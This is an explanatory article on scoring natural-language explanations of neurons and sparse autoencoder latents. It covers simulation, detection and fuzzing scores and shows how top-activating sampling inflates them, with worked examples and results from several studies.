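# Top-activating examples and the full activation distribution in scoring feature explanations

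## What a feature explanation is and how it gets a score

Automated interpretability methods use a language model to describe the internal parts of another neural network in ordinary language. For each part, the model writes a short explanation, such as "words related to American football positions". A separate test measures how well that explanation predicts when the part is active.

The methods exist because a language model has far too many parts for people to label by hand. In 2023 OpenAI released explanations written by GPT-4, each with a score, for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source version for collections of millions of features.

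### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and activations

The subject model is the network being studied. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its value on a given token is its activation. Neurons are hard to explain because many are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A short description of that neuron could only list those inputs.

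The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get better units. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the subject model's internal state as a few active entries out of a large dictionary. The entries are called latents, and in the version of Bricken and colleagues the encoder computes the activation of latent *i* as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here *x* is the list of neuron activations at one token, *W*ₑ is a learned weight matrix, and *b*_d and *b*ₑ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent stays at exactly zero until a weighted sum of neuron activations passes a threshold, then grows with the sum. A decoder rebuilds *x* from the latents. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues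 turned 512 neurons into 4,096 latents this way. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest latents.

Neurons and SAE latents go through the same explaining and scoring procedure, so one word, feature, covers both.

### What a feature's activations look like over a corpus

A feature's full activation distribution is all the values it takes over a body of text, including zeros. For an SAE latent, nearly all of those values are zero. A feature's density is the share of inputs on which it is active, and Bricken and colleagues put the typical density of their latents between one token in a thousand and one in a million. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied have at most about 60 active latents per token, so the average density in a dictionary of 131,000 latents is about 0.05% or less. Many latents are active even less often. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30%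 of the latents in one such dictionary were active no more than 200 times, and half of those were never active. Neurons are active much more often than latents. The average neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model was at zero on only 54% of the tokens in random passages.

Weak non-zero values usually far outnumber strong ones, so the histogram has a long tail. Researchers often sort these values by strength and divide them into ten groups of equal size, called activation deciles. If a latent is active on 2,000 tokens in a corpus of 10 million, each decile holds 200 tokens. The 20 top-activating examples, which a researcher would typically look at first, are a tenth of the highest decile, 1% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and two millionths of the corpus.

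For their human ratings, Bricken and colleagues divided the scale from zero to the maximum activation into eleven intervals of equal width, rather than using deciles. When the distribution has a long tail, the two methods give very different groups. The highest interval may contain only a few tokens, while the highest decile always contains a tenth of them and can include activations far below the maximum.

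### From corpus to explanation

The procedure starts by running a corpus through the subject model and recording where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used the 10 million tokens, split into stretches of 256 tokens. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature was active on at least one token.

These passages go to the explainer, the model (or person) that writes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model. Its prompt marks the active tokens with double angle brackets and lists their strengths after each passage. The prompt also contains worked examples. One marks "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in three passages, then gives the explanation "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The explainer must write a similar explanation for the real passages.

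The scorer, a model or person, reads the explanation and predicts the feature's activity on passages that the explainer did not see. Bricken and colleagues kept the two sets of passages separate and hid all true activations from the scorer, so it could learn about the feature only from the explanation. Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer 100 passages where the feature was active, ten from each decile, and 100 where it was inactive. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on writing explanations in a more formal language, used 50 of each, with the active passages again spread over ten bands of activation strength. Drawing a fixed number from each band is called stratified sampling.

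### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three scores are in common use, and they differ in what the scorer receives and what it has to return.

In simulation, the method of OpenAI's 2023 work, the scorer receives the explanation and a passage, and returns a predicted activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predicted ones *â*, with the tokens of all passages pooled:

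$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the true activations scores around 0. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change *r*. The scorer therefore has to get the pattern of highs and lows right, but not their absolute size. If it predicts the same value everywhere, which for a rare feature usually means zero everywhere, *r* is undefined; Bricken and colleagues scored such cases as zero. Atkinson and Feucht (*Automated Interpretability*, 2024) describe a stricter test from the OpenAI work, which puts the predicted activations back into the subject model and checks how much its output changes. This test took too much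 computation to run widely, and the OpenAI team mostly relied on the correlation.

Detection requires much less of the scorer, which receives whole passages with nothing marked and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. For the explanation about football positions, especially the tight end, the scorer should answer yes for a snippet about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

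Fuzzing returns to individual tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are right. Marks on "tight end" in the Gronkowski snippet are right, while marks on "about" and "men" in another football snippet are wrong. Implementations differ in how they make the wrong items. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, at first marked the wrong tokens in passages where the feature was active. In the stored fuzzing runs that Chen examined, the wrong items instead have marks in passages where the feature is inactive.

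Detection and fuzzing both produce a set of yes-or-no answers, and a common way to grade them is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of positive items accepted} + \text{share of negative items rejected}\big)$$

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The accuracy is balanced because the two kinds of item are often unequal in number. EleutherAI's first detection test had 50 active passages and 20 silent ones per feature, so a scorer that marked every passage as active would have had an accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

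An explanation's score is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it, because the three tests only partly agree. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. With "is" already marked, the scorer could easily match it to the description, but the description was too vague about context for the scorer to pick out the right passages. Another explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which pieces of the address the feature was active on.

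### Recall and precision

An explanation can be too narrow or too broad. Recall is the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, because "stop" also appears in many other contexts. "The word stop after don't" has high precision but misses every case with "won't". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies both standards, treating an explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on "all and only" the inputs that match.

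"Sensitivity" has two meanings in this literature. Paulo and colleagues use it for recall. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use it for the probability that a feature is active on text resembling its activating examples, which is precision measured without a written explanation. Both uses fit the statistical definition of sensitivity, the share of true cases that a detector catches. Paulo and colleagues treat the explanation as a detector of the feature's activations, while Tian and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of the concept.

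Bricken and colleagues also test the feature against the concept. One of their latents is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. They call this high specificity. In the terms above, the explanation "Arabic script" has a recall of 81%. The latent is also inactive on some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent is active instead. They discuss these gaps under sensitivity, but in the terms above the gaps lower the explanation's precision. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature explanations, confusingly labels its detection score "eleuther_recall", although the test also includes passages on which the latent is inactive.

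Balanced accuracy does not determine precision either, although Paulo and colleagues say that detection measures both precision and recall. It averages recall on the sampled passages with the share of silent passages that the scorer correctly rejects. For a rare feature, that share can be high even when precision is very low. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of active passages and wrongly accepts 5% of silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925, and on an evenly split test set, about 95% of the passages it accepts are active. In a corpus where one passage in a thousand activates the feature, the same scorer accepts about 50 silent passages for each active passage in the corpus, and its precision falls below 2%.

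### Two separate choices of examples

This procedure uses two sets of examples, one for the explainer to read and one to test the scorer, and the two sets can be chosen by different rules. The OpenAI team showed its explainer top-activating examples. For scoring, it used both random text and top-and-random sampling, which mixes the strongest examples with random ones. Bricken and colleagues spread both sets over the whole range of activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues varied what the explainer read while holding the scoring set fixed, which is the cleanest way to tell which of the two choices changed a score.

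Scores with the same name can use different samples of active passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines detection as telling top-activating passages from random ones. In the detection test used by Paulo and colleagues, only a tenth of the active passages come from the highest decile. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations could do very well on the first test and poorly on the second.

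This matters beyond weeding out individual bad explanations, because researchers also average scores over many features to judge how interpretable a whole network or SAE is. Paulo and colleagues concluded from such comparisons that SAE latents are more interpretable than neurons, and OpenAI reported that its technique "works poorly for larger models". OpenAI qualified what a high score meant, describing the roughly 1,000 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8 as ones whose "top-activating behavior" the explanation mostly accounts for. That qualification tends to get lost when researchers average the scores.

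Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the random draw of examples can affect scores when the sampling rule stays the same. For one small subject model, the draw of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. They tested only two subject models, with about 250 features per experiment. Average scores varied much less than the scores of individual features, as one would expect, since random error largely cancels over many features. But a rule that always favours the strongest activations can push the scores of most features in the same direction, and averaging over more features does not remove this bias.

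## Why scores on the strongest examples come out too high

The most direct way to check an explanation is to see whether it fits the feature's top-activating examples. Human raters have checked neurons in image models this way since at least 2015, and *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues) reports that crowdsourced evaluations still typically cover only the highest-activating inputs. Some evaluations of language models do the same with a model as the rater. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which introduces an SAE method, gave GPT-4o the top-activating contexts of 100 latents, had it describe and score each latent, and used the mean score as the method's interpretability score. An explanation can do well on this kind of check and still be wrong about most of what the feature does.

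### What a check on top examples measures

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) expresses such checks in a common notation called NeuronEval. It uses two lists, *a* and *c*, with one entry per input. The entries in *a* are the feature's activations, and those in *c* record whether the explanation fits each input, according to a human rater, a labelled dataset or a model. Every score is a function of *a* and *c*, and the notation covers 19 earlier methods that look quite different.

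To turn activations into yes or no, a function *B* sets the strongest fraction α of them to 1 and the rest to 0. With α = 0.05, for example, only the top 5% count as active. *B* also rounds *c* to 0 or 1. The share of top examples that the explanation fits is

$$s = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\lVert B(a)\rVert_1} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of top examples that the explanation fits, and *FN* is the number that it misses. The score *s* is recall, except that "active" now means "among the strongest α". It doesn't depend on how many of the remaining passages in the corpus the explanation fits, so the explanation "text" gets a perfect score for any feature of a language model.

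Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. They score four explanations of the neuron by recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
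|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", because a rater who sees only the three active images does not see that the neuron is inactive on the bear. Precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog", because it does not penalize an explanation for being too narrow. Only IoU scores the correct explanation, "pet", above both alternatives.

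This neuron is either on or off, so the example leaves out a second problem. If the neuron were also weakly active on pictures of pet food, a high threshold would count those pictures as inactive, and the explanation "pet" would still have perfect recall even if it missed all of them.

### Adding random text to the test

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) computed OpenAI's simulation scores with top-and-random sampling. They chose half of the test excerpts because they contained the neuron's strongest activations and the other half at random, then calculated a single correlation over all of them. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the test set had five excerpts of each kind.

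Descriptions of the earlier steps differ slightly. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, from which the explainer receives the five strongest. Atkinson and Feucht describe selecting the top 20 from 50,000 examples.

Atkinson and Feucht also describe two reasons for the mixture. First, neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. Second, a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and the OpenAI team wanted to use the top excerpts to test whether their method would work if someone solved that problem.

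The team's scores on random text alone were generally low and fell in later layers, while scores on top-activating and random text together were more encouraging. The released data include top-activating excerpts, random samples from several activation quantiles and a fully random sample. A copy of the release notes on Ecosyste.ms links to a list of neurons that "score high on random, possibly monosemantic?", which suggests that the team saw a high random-only score as a sign that a neuron has a single meaning.

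The team also used top-and-random scores when they searched for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that would be easier to explain than single neurons. The search alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to raise its score. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A search that raises a score directly can also exploit whatever the score doesn't measure, so random-only scores for these directions would be better evidence.

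In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAE latents' scores on random fragments alone with their scores on a mix of top-activating and random fragments. They called random fragments the "true test" when the sample is large. Random-only scores were significantly lower, so including top-activating fragments had inflated the scores. The latents still beat the baselines on random fragments alone, especially in early layers.

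In another experiment from the same project, mixing top and random fragments did hide that advantage. The 2023 LessWrong post *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports scores for features learned from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. On top-and-random scores, the learned features did no better than single positions in that list, but they did better on both top fragments and random fragments when the researchers scored the two separately.

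Scores on the strongest examples come out too high because some positions in the residual stream stay high throughout a fragment. One such position was high in text made up largely of numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to tell those fragments from random ones, but it explained none of the variation within a fragment. Suppose a feature averages 10 across the top fragments and 0 across the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each group. Predicting 10 for every token in the top fragments and 0 for every token in the random ones gives a correlation of 0.98, even though the prediction captures no variation inside either group.

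The post and the protocol from Cunningham and colleagues also restrict which fragments count as random. In the post, the feature's activation must vary within a random fragment, so the test excludes passages where the feature is inactive throughout. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same protocol and defaults to top-and-random scoring. It also skips any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments, which removes the rarest features from the average.

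### A worked example

The effect can be large. In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 tokens, a feature has activation 10 on 100 tokens, 2 on 900 and 0 on the remaining 99,000. Its explanation fits all 100 tokens with activation 10 and none of those with activation 2. It also fits 1% of the tokens with activation 0, which is 990 false matches.

Recall is 1.00 (100 of 100) on the top examples but 0.10 (100 of 1,000) on all active tokens. Precision is about 0.09 (100 of 1,090).

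For the correlation over all tokens, let the prediction be 1 where the explanation fits and 0 elsewhere. The mean activation is 0.028 and the mean prediction is 0.0109. The standard deviations are 0.368 and 0.104, and the mean of the product is 0.01. This gives

$$r = \frac{0.01 - 0.028\times 0.0109}{0.368\times 0.104} \approx 0.25$$

If half the tokens in a sample are strong and half are random, the correlation rises to 0.99 for the same feature and explanation. This happens because the ratio of strong tokens to false matches changes from about 1:10 in the corpus to about 100:1 in the sample.

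The gap is smaller when the sample consists of passages, as in the OpenAI method, because even a top passage contains many tokens that don't activate the feature. Suppose a sample has ten passages of 64 tokens, five of the passages each contain one token guaranteed to activate the feature strongly, and all other tokens are typical of the corpus. The correlation is then about 0.67, still far above 0.25.

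Removing the 990 false matches separates the two kinds of error:

| Measure | With false matches | Without false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on top examples | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall on all active tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, half top and half random | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, all tokens | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Even 0.86 is too high for an explanation that misses 900 of the 1,000 active tokens, which carry 64% of the summed activation (1,800 out of 2,800). Missing them barely lowers the correlation because it depends on squared activations. Each strong token contributes 100 to the sum of squares and each weak one contributes 4, so the 100 strong tokens account for 10,000 of the total of 13,600, or about 74%. When the explanation has no false matches and the feature is rare, the correlation is close to the square root of that share, √0.74 ≈ 0.86.

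An explanation that fits all 1,000 active tokens and nothing else has a lower correlation, 0.76. A yes-or-no prediction gives weak and strong tokens the same value, which lowers the correlation more than leaving out the weak tokens does. A simulator that predicts strengths can avoid this, but only if the explanation specifies which tokens are weak. Scoring on all inputs therefore catches false matches much better than top-and-random sampling does, but it can still favour an explanation that covers only the strongest activations.

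### Two tests for scoring metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the errors in the pets example into two tests for metrics. Each test alters the correct list *c* for a feature. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs, roughly doubling their number, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A reliable metric should score the altered list lower than the correct one.

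They put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if this happened more than 90% of the time in every test. They used units from vision and language models in eight settings, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed the extra-labels test because it never fell. Balanced accuracy also failed that test, as expected, since it is insensitive to low precision for rare features. For a neuron active on one input in a thousand, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005.

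Pearson correlation passed when they sampled inputs uniformly. It failed the extra-labels test when they used top-and-random sampling, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. For the simulated neurons, the failure depends on density:

| Share of inputs on which the neuron is active | Correlation falls, uniform sampling | Correlation falls, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% of trials | 100% of trials |
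| 10% | 100% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column is close to the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs carries an extra label. That chance is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, at a density of 1%, and 2.5% at a density of 0.1%. If no random input carries an extra label, the test has almost no way to show that the explanation is too broad.

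A larger mixed sample would not solve this. For a neuron active on one input in a thousand, doubling the number of positive labels lowers the correlation over the whole corpus from 1 to 0.71. The correlation falls only to 0.999 in a half-top, half-random sample, even one of unlimited size. Most SAE latents are at least this rare, so a mixed sample is least informative for the features researchers now study most.

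On units from trained models, the top-and-random correlation fell in 60% of cases in the extra-labels test and 88% in the missing-labels test. The second figure is just under the pass mark, so top-and-random scoring is much better at exposing explanations that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. In an example from the LessWrong post, a feature was active on £, € and $, but its explanation mentioned only the dollar sign, and its top-and-random score was 0.38. The missed symbols were in the top-activating fragments, so omitting them from the explanation could lower the score.

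When a real explanation is too broad, the extra examples it covers are rarely random. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on an image classifier, using real broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the results as essentially identical to those with random labels. The same metrics passed, but the figure for top-and-random correlation rose from 47% to 70%, so random labels somewhat overstate that metric's weakness in this setting.

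Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones for units whose true concept is known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 when inputs were sampled uniformly and 0.66 when they were a mix of top-activating and random examples, slightly below recall at 0.67. Part of the gap may come from the mix containing only 50 inputs. Most of these units were in the final layer of a classifier, and the researchers warn that hidden units may behave differently.

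*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 hidden neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had OpenAI scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each explanation, then checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they found text on which the neuron was active at any strength above zero and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the explanation. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday music classes and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but inactive on "Thursday" in another sentence.

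Among these neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the OpenAI score. All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, so this correlation is only weak evidence about whether the score can separate good explanations from poor ones over its whole range. The error rates are more informative because they come from the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons.

A metric can pass both label tests and still ignore weak activations. The missing-labels test deletes labels at random, so it removes strong and weak examples alike. An explanation written from top examples would be more likely to miss the weak ones, and the worked example shows that correlation, which passes the test, can stay high when they are missed. F1 and IoU depend on the threshold. If every non-zero activation counts as active, the explanation without false matches has an F1 of 0.18. If only the top 0.1% counts, its F1 is 1.00. Oikarinen and colleagues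 usually chose the α that performed best on a small set of validation neurons, so the threshold could still exclude weak activations.

### When oversampling the strongest examples is reasonable

The main argument for top-and-random sampling is that it requires fewer judgements from people or models. In the worked example, 50 random tokens have a 39% chance of containing any active token and a 5% chance of containing a strong one. Most such samples would have no variation in activation, so the correlation would be undefined. Collecting 25 strong tokens at random would take about 25,000 judgements, while sampling them directly takes 25. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that human labels on a random sample tend to be noisy because most of the inputs do not contain the concept.

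Oversampling therefore reduces the variance of a score for a given budget. The estimate is valid for the whole corpus only if the calculation weights each input to correct for how often the sampling rule selects it. The OpenAI score does not apply these weights.

An uncorrected score can still support a claim about top-activating behaviour, which is the kind of claim OpenAI made about its best explanations. It can also help choose between two explanations that differ on strong examples, as "dollar sign" and "currency symbols" do. It is much less reliable for choosing between "currency symbols" and a broader description, because the random half of the sample will seldom contain text that only the broader description matches.

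Comparisons between features are riskier, because the size of the bias depends on density and on how activations vary within a passage. This changed the ranking in the case of the Pythia residual stream. Polysemanticity also gives little reason to use the mixture as a general measure of interpretability. If a neuron's strongest examples share one meaning and its weaker activations have several others, half the sample represents the first meaning, and a small random half may include none of the other meanings.

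## How explanations score from the strongest activations to the weakest

Researchers group a feature's active inputs by activation strength and score the explanation on each group separately. This shows where on the activation scale the explanation starts to fail, which a single score does not show.

Researchers first tested explanations across a range of activations in image models. OpenAI researchers studying curve detectors and multimodal neurons hand-labelled images from several ranges of a neuron's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two images strongly activates a unit, and people predicted less accurately when the examples came from below the extremes. Later studies of SAE latents also found a decline, but measured it in very different ways.

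### One person's ratings of activation intervals

Bricken and colleagues thought that earlier research, including their own, had focused too much on the strongest examples, which can make a polysemantic neuron look as if it has one meaning. One of the team therefore did a blind rating of examples from the eleven equal-width intervals, covering 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons.

For each feature he first formed an interpretation, using activations from the whole range as well as the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. He then gave points on five questions:

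| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the active tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted next tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, does the feature promote them clearly less than the ones that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a feature with full marks on the third question cannot gain points on the fourth. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis, while the median interval of a latent scored 12.

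Higher intervals fitted the interpretation better than lower ones. The total score shows this only roughly, because only the question about active tokens depends directly on the interval. The other questions mostly concern the feature as a whole and are worth up to 9 points together, so an interval could score above the team's threshold even if its tokens did not fit the interpretation at all. The ratings also cover only about 2.5 of the eleven intervals per feature on average, so comparing high and low intervals partly means comparing different features.

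The same team's automated scores can't show how much worse the predictions are for weak activations, because each feature's score is a single rank correlation across all activation levels. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote explanations and predicted activations for 540 tokens per feature, half of them in passages chosen from across the intervals. Latents scored clearly higher than neurons, so their advantage does not depend on testing only the strongest activations.

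### Counting Arabic tokens

For a few latents, the team could replace the rater with a rule. Arabic script has its own ranges of character codes, so a program can check whether each token is Arabic. Of the tokens that barely activate the Arabic latent, 25% are Arabic, compared with 98% of those with an activation above 5.

The overall figure of 81% doesn't show this steep decline. Even at the weakest activations, though, Arabic is about 190 times as common as in the corpus as a whole, so the explanation "Arabic script" is still informative about these tokens despite being wrong for about three quarters of them.

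The slope can also vary between latents for the same concept. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model with the same design from a different random starting point and found a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first latent. The second latent was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1.

A rule can also exaggerate the decline. Another latent is active on DNA sequences, and the team's rule for DNA accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations the rule and the latent often disagreed, but when the researchers read a grid of examples from different activation levels, all but two of the disagreements were DNA that the rule had missed, for instance because of a space between two triplets. The Arabic rule similarly counts punctuation shared with other scripts as non-Arabic,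 so some of the tokens in the other 75% may belong to Arabic text.

### Rubric ratings in a larger model

Rules like these don't work for abstract concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling to the public, and used a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, as the rater. It read text on which a latent was active and compared the active tokens with the latent's description, using a scale of four steps:

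- 3: the description cleanly identifies the active text.
- 2: it is only loosely related to the active text, or it fits the context nearby.
- 1: it is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the active text.
- 0: it is irrelevant to the whole context.

Templeton and colleagues had the model rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which they described as responding to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They report that inputs with strong activations all fitted the descriptions well and that the fit loosened as activation weakened.

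Text that weakly activates a latent can still be loosely related to its explanation. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent appears to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A yes-or-no test would count such a landmark as a miss for the explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge", just like a recipe or a tax form, but the rubric can give it a 1 or a 2. Part of the decline in other studies could therefore come from near misses that their scoring method can't record.

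The main limit is the sample of four latents. The researchers chose them because they were straightforward to interpret, which makes a model's ratings more reliable, and warned that they do not represent the SAEs as a whole. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. They also applied the rubric to randomly chosen latents and neurons and found the latents more specific than the neurons, but that comparison doesn't measure how quickly the fit declines within each latent or neuron.

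### Detection and fuzzing by decile

Cheaper scoring made larger samples possible. In 2024 EleutherAI scored model-written explanations for 350 GPT-2 latents separately in each activation decile. Weak activations were harder to score, especially for SAEs with fewer latents. This suggests that how steeply scores fall from strong to weak activations depends partly on the SAE, not just on the quality of the explanation.

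Paulo and colleagues then tested more than 500 latents. To compare scores by activation level, they used an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the explanations. Each latent's test set had ten passages from each decile of its activations and 100 passages on which it did not activate.

In both detection and fuzzing, accuracy fell toward the lowest deciles. It fell most steeply for explanations written from top-activating examples, but it also fell when the explainer had read passages from the whole distribution.

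The overall scores give little hint of this. For explanations written from all deciles, the median was 0.77 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 on both tests for explanations assigned at random. To see how much of a decline such a score can hide, write *r*_d for the share of active passages in decile *d* that the scorer classifies correctly, and *s* for the share of silent passages that it correctly rejects. With equal numbers of active and silent passages, accuracy is

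$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10} r_d + s\right)$$

Suppose that *r*_d falls in equal steps from the highest decile to the lowest, by a total of *D*. The average over deciles is *D*/2 below the value in the highest decile, and *A* is half that amount, *D*/4, lower than it would be if all the active passages came from the highest decile. A fall of 20 percentage points in recall from the highest decile to the lowest therefore lowers *A* by only 5 points. A collapse confined to one decile is even harder to notice. If recall in the lowest decile dropped from 0.8 to zero and nothing else changed, *A* would fall by 0.04.

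Accuracy within a decile also needs a comparison, because every passage in a decile is active. In detection, a scorer that labels every passage active gets 100% in all ten deciles. Paulo and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy on silent passages next to the deciles and included random explanations as a baseline.

With ten passages per decile, a single latent's accuracy in each decile has a standard error of about 14 percentage points if the true accuracy is 70%. Averaging over 500 latents brings the standard error below 1 point if the passages are independent, so the study estimates the average decline much more reliably than it identifies the latents that decline most.

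The scorer may also reject weakly active passages that a person would accept. In a separate check, people rated how well 81 explanations described the active tokens in 700 passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. This agreement is reasonable but imperfect, and the check did not compare people and models at each activation level.

### Intruder detection

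A low score on weak activations can mean that the activations follow a pattern the explanation leaves out, or that they have no recognisable pattern. Any test that starts from a written explanation fails to distinguish these two cases.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the written explanation. Their intruder task works as follows:

1. The researchers pick one of a latent's ten activation deciles at random and draw four passages of 32 tokens from it.
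2. They add a fifth passage, the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one.
3. They mark the active tokens in the four passages. In the intruder they mark randomly chosen tokens, matching the average number of marks in the others.
4. A person or a language model sees all five and picks the intruder.

A rater who guesses is right 20% of the time. To do better, the rater has to notice what the four active passages have in common, but doesn't have to describe it.

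The subject model was SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. The SAEs were trained on the output of the neurons in four of its layers. The researchers tested 56 latents, about 14 per layer. They did the human part of the task themselves, with about 10 to 20 prompts per latent and without knowing which decile they were looking at.

Human accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Across all the data, accuracy was up to 20% higher in the highest decile than in the lowest, but even in the lowest it was well above chance. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even in the lower deciles.

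These results suggest that both causes are real. For the most interpretable latents, weak activations have a pattern that raters can recognise from four examples, so an explanation that fails on them is incomplete. For the latents below 30%, a better explanation would probably not help much, because raters could barely tell the active passages from the intruder.

The human figures for individual deciles are rough, because the 560 to 1,120 prompts leave only about 56 to 112 per decile. The standard error is roughly 4 to 6 percentage points, and would be larger if it accounted for prompts about the same latent tending to succeed or fail together. Language models provide more data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 50 prompts per latent, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, although the human found most latents somewhat more interpretable than the model did. On a smaller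 set of 40 latents, with only three to five prompts each, the correlation between two human raters was 0.87.

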